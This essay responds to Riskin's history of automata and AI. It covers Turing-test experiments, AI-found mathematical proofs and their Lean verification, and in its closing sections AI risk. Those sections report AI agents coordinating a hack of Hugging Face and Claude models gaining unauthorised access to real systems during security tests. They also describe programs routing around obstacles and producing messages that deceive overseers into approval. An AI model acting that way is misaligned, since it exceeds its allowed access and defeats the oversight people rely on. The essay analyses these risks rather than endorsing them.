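Sympathy is a much less dependable way of finding out whether an unfamiliar thing has a mind. It can miss minds that are there, since, as Riskin observes, people have probably always declined to assume that other people think. It also leads people to see minds where there are none. This is *projection*, the habit of attributing thought or feeling to a machine because of how it behaves. In an example from her own research, Riskin told Carroll about the hydraulic grottoes that Descartes described, where water and pipes made a figure of Diana flee as a visitor stepped in. She said Descartes stressed how the figures seemed to engage with him and respond.

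Riskin could reply, correctly, that the engagement in the grotto only seemed reciprocal, but the visitor can judge only by how it seems. In the same conversation with Carroll, she said that interpretation "goes all the way down" in science, and that this does not taint science because interpretation can still be rigorous and aim at truth. That fits her view of other minds, since taking someone to be a thinking person is also an interpretation. But a rigorous interpreter needs a way to discover mistakes, and fellow feeling does not provide one. She did not discuss chatbots in the interview or say whether a machine could have a mind, so it does not revise the 2023 essay.

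People who know these programs well also have different impressions of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was fairly confident that AI already showed signs of sentience, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Michael Pollan Says AI Isn’t Conscious*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he cannot be sure that its chatbot Claude isn't conscious. The writer Michael Pollan thinks AI is not conscious but that plants might be, a view similar in spirit to Riskin's sympathy for Lamarck.

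### Chatbots take the authentic test

In 2023 some commentators said that chatbots had already passed the Turing Test. Riskin suspected they meant only that readers struggled to tell machine-written text from human writing. To pass the real test, she insisted, a machine had to fool people at least 30% of the time in five minutes of determined questioning, with a hidden human as the alternative.

The 30% mark was never very demanding. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled ten of thirty judges at the Royal Society, and The Paris Review questioned even then whether this was a historic event. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025) reports a test in which each participant talked to one partner, human or machine, for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA (a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s) 22% of the time, and actual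 humans only 67% of the time. They had no second partner for comparison, so this still was not the game Riskin had in mind.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, ran that game. They released their results in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in May 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each interrogator knew they were chatting with one human and one program at once, on a split screen, and had to pick the human after five minutes. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, including students at the university and recruits from an online platform. A separate replication allowed fifteen minutes.

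| System | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

The persona was instructions to play a human character with a particular style of talking. With it, GPT-4.5 beat the real people it competed against. Even without it, both newer models passed the 30% mark that Riskin had taken from Turing. Her doubt was reasonable in 2023, but this experiment resolved it.

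The effect of the persona also matters for Riskin's trial of ChatGPT, because the flat, eager manner she heard was at least partly a default setting that instructions could replace. Bergen said the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and Jones credited them with human-sounding directness and humour. Riskin was charmed by much the same qualities in Turing's imaginary machine.

A Finnish experiment gives some reason to doubt Bergen's suggestion that the models might be less able to work out for themselves how to seem human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT to write its own instructions for passing as human. These included using incomplete sentences, small hesitations, forgotten details and a little sarcasm, and avoiding lists and "continual friendly validation". The researchers predicted that Finns would catch the model, then ran 36 games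 in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. At the end, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

With so few games, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 of their assessments they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and only two of those assessments were correct. Riskin and her teaching assistants had detected machine-written essays in 2023 by their featureless prose, though she allowed that this might work only "for the moment". In Finland, judging by style was less accurate than guessing. Asking about memories, tastes and feelings was slightly more accurate than guessing, which lends a little support to Riskin's view that the machine lacks a self.

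Results vary with the setting. Segersven and Henttonen mention other versions of the test that came out differently, and an earlier trial among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. In a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) used 1,916 human judges to compare 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, from conversation to detecting objects in pictures.

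### Why passing does not settle the matter

Riskin wrote that the programs are not intelligent "whether or not" they pass the Turing test, so a pass neither contradicts her nor shows that she is right. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, separates the question of whether language models have passed from whether passing is a sign of intelligence, and notes that some people accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Segersven and Henttonen say it measures whether a program can pass as a member of a particular social world, but that dismissing this as surface mimicry underrates the competence that fluent conversation takes.

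In one exchange from Finland, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answered that they should worry less about what others think and keep up the hobbies they like, even the slightly embarrassing ones. The judge thought this was the human because of the casual spelling, but it was the model. Jones calls the Turing Test "a game about lying for the models", and Riskin is correct about the character who gave that advice, because it appeared to be a person with a childhood and some regrets, and no such person existed.

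Even if the character doesn't exist, the system that invented it might understand something, just as a real novelist can invent a fictional narrator. Riskin moves between intelligence, thought, personhood and an "I" as if they always went together, but a program might understand a question about childhood without being a person or having had a childhood.

The literary scholar Leif Weatherby reaches a conclusion similar to Riskin's by a different argument. Robots for the Rest of Us reports that in his book *Language Machines*, he argues that language requires neither a mind nor intentions, because language models have neither. If he is right, good conversation is not evidence of a mind. Riskin cannot go that far, because she concedes that machines able to converse as Turing imagined "might be a different matter".

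Riskin's concession leaves it unclear what conversation would now count as an indication of intelligence. She had a meeting of minds in view, and five minutes with a stranger, under instructions to deceive, is not one. But she also wrote that the machines she was imagining would be "fundamentally different from the generative AIs". If a generative AI did talk for months with the modesty and wit of Turing's invented machine, Riskin would have to either accept the conversation as an indication of intelligence or hold that how engineers built the program matters more than anything it could say.

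## What the history can say about AI capabilities and risk

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a fraud, but he reasoned from a false belief about machines. Riskin describes his essay, which compared the Turk with Babbage's calculating engine. Poe thought a machine could calculate, because a calculation follows a fixed course from beginning to end, so he accepted the engine as genuine. Chess has no such course, since each move depends on what the opponent has just done, and Poe did not believe that a machine could respond to an opponent.

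### Poe, Deep Blue and what counts as intelligence

This reasoning baffled Riskin's engineering students, who saw no reason why a machine couldn't respond to each move. Descartes would have agreed with them. He knew the responsive figures in the royal grottoes, and such machines were already old in his day. By the end of the fifteenth century, the French château of Hesdin had a lectern that blackened anyone who tried to read the ballads on it. Descartes took for granted what Poe ruled out two centuries later, so belief in responsive machines did not simply grow as engineering improved. Not everyone in 1836 shared Poe's view, since spectators who took the Turk for a real chess-playing machine must have thought that a machine could respond.

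In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Many people then decided that playing chess did not need intelligence after all, and named the board game Go as the real test. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

Defenders of AI say that critics move the goalposts by setting a new test after a machine passes the old one. In Riskin's view, there was never a fixed goal to move, because what people count as intelligent depends on when they live and which machines they have around them.

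Both descriptions can be right, about different people. Someone who said in 1990 that chess requires a mind, and in 1998 that it doesn't, should explain the change, and there may be a good explanation. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and people learned from this that a narrow procedure could do what they had supposed needed broad thinking. Changing a definition after learning something is reasonable, but it is more suspicious when the change always excludes whatever machines have become able to do, as when weaving patterned silk stopped counting as intelligent work once a loom could do it.

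The pattern may be repeating in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. El Comercio's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (2026) reported talk of an "existential crisis" in the field and a judgement that the solution showed no creative leap. Creativity may well be a better criterion than chess, but it is useful only if its proponents can say beforehand what a creative proof would look like.

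### Which lessons hold up

The simplest lesson from the automata is that exhibitors oversold them, so people presenting AI today are probably overselling it too. Recent AI results in mathematics offer some support. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written mathematics papers within a day because of a sign error. About 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

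These figures justify checking the next announcement, but not rejecting it unchecked. The other 18 Erdős solutions were not in that group, and about 250 of the files did not have that fault. People found the errors by examining particular papers and files. Poe relied instead on a general belief about what machines can do, and his argument would have led him to conclude that Deep Blue, like the Turk, had a person hidden inside.

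Even accurate debunking goes out of date quickly. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly explained that a new result about prime numbers had brought the Riemann hypothesis no closer to solution, but anyone who took this as a forecast was wrong by November.

It is more useful to ask what an exhibitor has staged and who did the work, because the answer can differ between cases. After announcing the Navier–Stokes solution, OpenAI corrected itself and acknowledged the contribution of Spanish researchers, according to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), whose headline includes the quotation "The method is ours."

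The same question applies to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete version of the proof that a computer could check. It ran to 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had spent years developing methods for encoding such a proof, and since 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort to complete one for Fermat. Their work helps explain how Claude finished in 11 days, but it does not make Claude's part a trick. Buzzard called the achievement "extraordinary".

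Riskin's history leads her to distrust any fixed line between mind and machine. Hero of Alexandria, a first-century engineer, built mechanical birds that ran on siphons. Aristotle had taught that living things move themselves at will, while water naturally sinks. A siphon makes water climb, often starting and stopping, so it could look wilful. People now explain minds in terms of information, programming and feedback, and Riskin expects these concepts to seem as remote one day as the idea of a wilful siphon.

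This is as much a reason to doubt Riskin's flat statement that generative AIs are not intelligent as it is to doubt an engineer who says that thinking simply is information processing. Her definition of intelligence, as reflective and interpretive thinking by someone within, also has a history. She could answer that a definition with a history may still be correct, just as whales are mammals even though people once classed them as fish. But then she has to defend her definition on its merits, and she can't use the story of Deep Blue to do that.

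### The Duck, the Turk and a proof

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the decades-old Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Navier–Stokes followed in September. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that settles the invariant subspace problem. The paper is short enough to compare with the old automata.

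The problem concerns linear operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every such operator keeps the vectors of at least one line on that line. The line is an *invariant subspace*, and mathematicians use such subspaces to break a complicated operator into simpler parts. They wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting that matters most to physics, must also have a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

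Experts had struggled with the invariant subspace problem for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that in the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. That left the Hilbert case open. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that such a subspace always exists in the Hilbert case, but withdrew it after a gap was found a few days later. Enflo posted another argument for the same conclusion in 2023.

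Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The construction uses finite-dimensional blocks of growing size, couples copies of the same block by small perturbations, and takes a limit. The proof then assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. An internal research model found the argument on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude on the wording.

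| | Vaucanson's Duck | The Turk | Claude's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens inside | Clockwork moves the body, but nothing digests | Levers move the arm, and a person chooses the moves | A model works out a construction and an argument |
| What the exhibitor staged | The droppings | The apparently empty cabinet | Nothing in the theorem, though people helped with the wording |
| Who can inspect it | The owner, and one careful observer decades later | The owner and the hidden player | Anyone can check the proof, but outsiders cannot watch the model at work |

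Spectators had to take Kempelen's word for what was in the cabinet, but outsiders can check Anthropic's theorem for themselves because the company also released the proof in Lean. A computer accepts a proof in this programming language only if every step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the proof, which passed three separate checking programs. The auditors also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and the proof failed, as it should.

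Readers still have to trust the checker, though not the exhibitor. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a very short bogus proof pass in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The invariant subspace files use version 4.34.1, which fixes the bug. Using several independent checkers gives further protection.

A computer also cannot tell whether a formal statement is the one people cared about. Anthropic acknowledges this in its files and lists small differences between the paper and the Lean version, including a factor of two in one estimate. Someone who knows the subject must compare the two. The auditors did so, unpacking the definitions and confirming that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces.

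Lean can verify the theorem's proof but not who found it, so the account of how Claude did so comes from Anthropic. For there to be a hidden player here too, Anthropic would have needed a mathematician who had solved a problem that defeated the experts for decades and was willing to give up the credit.

Claude did have the ordinary kind of help that mathematicians routinely get from one another's work. On 5 November, while working on the proof, it read a construction from OpenAI's October result on a more modest version of the question. OpenAI had kept the blocks apart by a method that would not settle the full problem, and Claude coupled them instead. The paper acknowledges OpenAI's contribution.

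### What a correct proof leaves open

The proof is conclusive evidence of capability. It answers a question that nobody had answered before, and it survives the closest inspection anyone has devised, unlike the ChatGPT answers that Riskin likened to a stage set.

The theorem about operators does not refute Riskin's main argument. In The New York Review of Books she called the programming approaches that Turing described "tremendously powerful" and wrote that they had remade the world, but she complained that they had brought no one any closer to understanding living intelligence.

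The result is harder to reconcile with her view that a machine searches only at random or by a fixed rule, never interpretively. Claude took an idea from someone else's paper and changed it to fit a harder problem. If a student did this, a teacher would say the student understood the paper. Riskin could reply that a student is also aware of understanding it, and no theorem can show whether Claude is. So the proof is good evidence of a working grasp of the mathematics, but not evidence either way about awareness.

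A proof can pass a computer's checks without anyone understanding it. Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the Riemann proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. Novaknown counts 17.4 million lines of Lean, which passed six checkers though no human had read them, and notes that nobody could explain why the proof works. For the invariant subspace result, the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough for human readers. Vaucanson's Piper was valuable because Vaucanson learned from it how pipers blow. By that standard, the five-page invariant subspace proof is more valuable than the Riemann proof, at least until someone finds a way to read the longer one.

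### Riskin on danger

Riskin's essay describes the 2023 warnings about AI without rebutting them. She reports fears that AI could make truth indistinguishable from disinformation, cause catastrophes in systems such as air traffic control or nuclear weapons, and escape human control. She mentions the open letter that March calling for a pause in development, and remarks that thousands of its signers had been building the technology. She also quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She then observes that Turing's imaginary machines were not menacing at all, and describes them.

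Riskin returns to the subject of danger only in her last lines. She writes that Frankenstein's monster is the wrong comparison for generative AI because his intellect and emotions made him monstrous. She instead proposes Charybdis, the whirlpool that nearly destroyed Odysseus. It endlessly swallows the world and belches it out, and is "hollow to the very depths."

Calling AI "hollow" does not show that it is safe, since Charybdis has no mind and still drowns sailors. If anything, the image understates the danger, because a whirlpool stays in one place and a careful captain can steer around it, while an AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for another route.

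The harm Riskin describes at greatest length was done by people to other people. In the first half of the twentieth century, intelligence testers treated the mind as a single measurable quantity, and the eugenics movement took this as a founding axiom. Later eugenicists attributed qualities of mind to DNA. Riskin argues that people used these reductive models to justify unequal schooling by race, class and sex, and tens of thousands of forced sterilisations. She thinks the founders of AI took the same approach to its extreme by reducing intelligence until none was left.

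Riskin does not accuse Turing of any bad purpose, and points out that he was himself a victim. In 1952 the British government sentenced him to hormone treatment for homosexuality. The connection also doesn't show that reductive accounts of mind are false. Someone who believes that every mind is a mechanism can also believe that everyone has a mind, and then the belief doesn't justify mistreating anyone. Her history supports a narrower warning against ranking people by a score and then treating the score as their worth, and this warning still applies if machines get the highest scores.

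### Whether danger depends on an inner life

Many arguments about AI risk depend only on competent behaviour, which Deep Blue showed when it beat Kasparov without any desire to win. If a system is good at getting results, works towards something other than what people wanted, and nobody stops it in time, harm follows whether or not the system feels anything.

We can describe how a program pursues a goal or deceives an overseer without assuming that it wants anything, even if those terms seem to imply that it does. The program may reach a certain outcome from many starting points, get around obstacles, and produce messages that lead its overseers to approve. If the outcome is a stolen password, the overseers have the same problem whichever description we use.

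Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses misalignment, which means a model working towards ends its developers did not intend. Its central claims about misalignment concern hidden capabilities, harmful tendencies and the safeguards that might contain them, and none depends on whether Claude is conscious. Real incidents call for the same kind of analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for example, examines how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days.

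Capability matters more directly to estimates of risk. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. An estimate that relies mainly on limited capabilities becomes less reassuring as models improve.

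The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from that summer's models to be low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Evidence that the models could not do this research would lower both estimates, but calling them hollow does not.

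How people talk about machine minds can affect how they handle the risks of AI. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's own operational security failure. It also names two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Such language can be useful if it helps engineers predict what a model will do. But it also makes the model sound like a misbehaving employee, and a reader may forget that people had deliberately run it without its usual safeguards, or that in three of the cases a misconfigured test environment had let it reach the internet.

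The Turk's audiences credited a machine with a person's skill, and people can just as easily blame a machine for a person's mistake.
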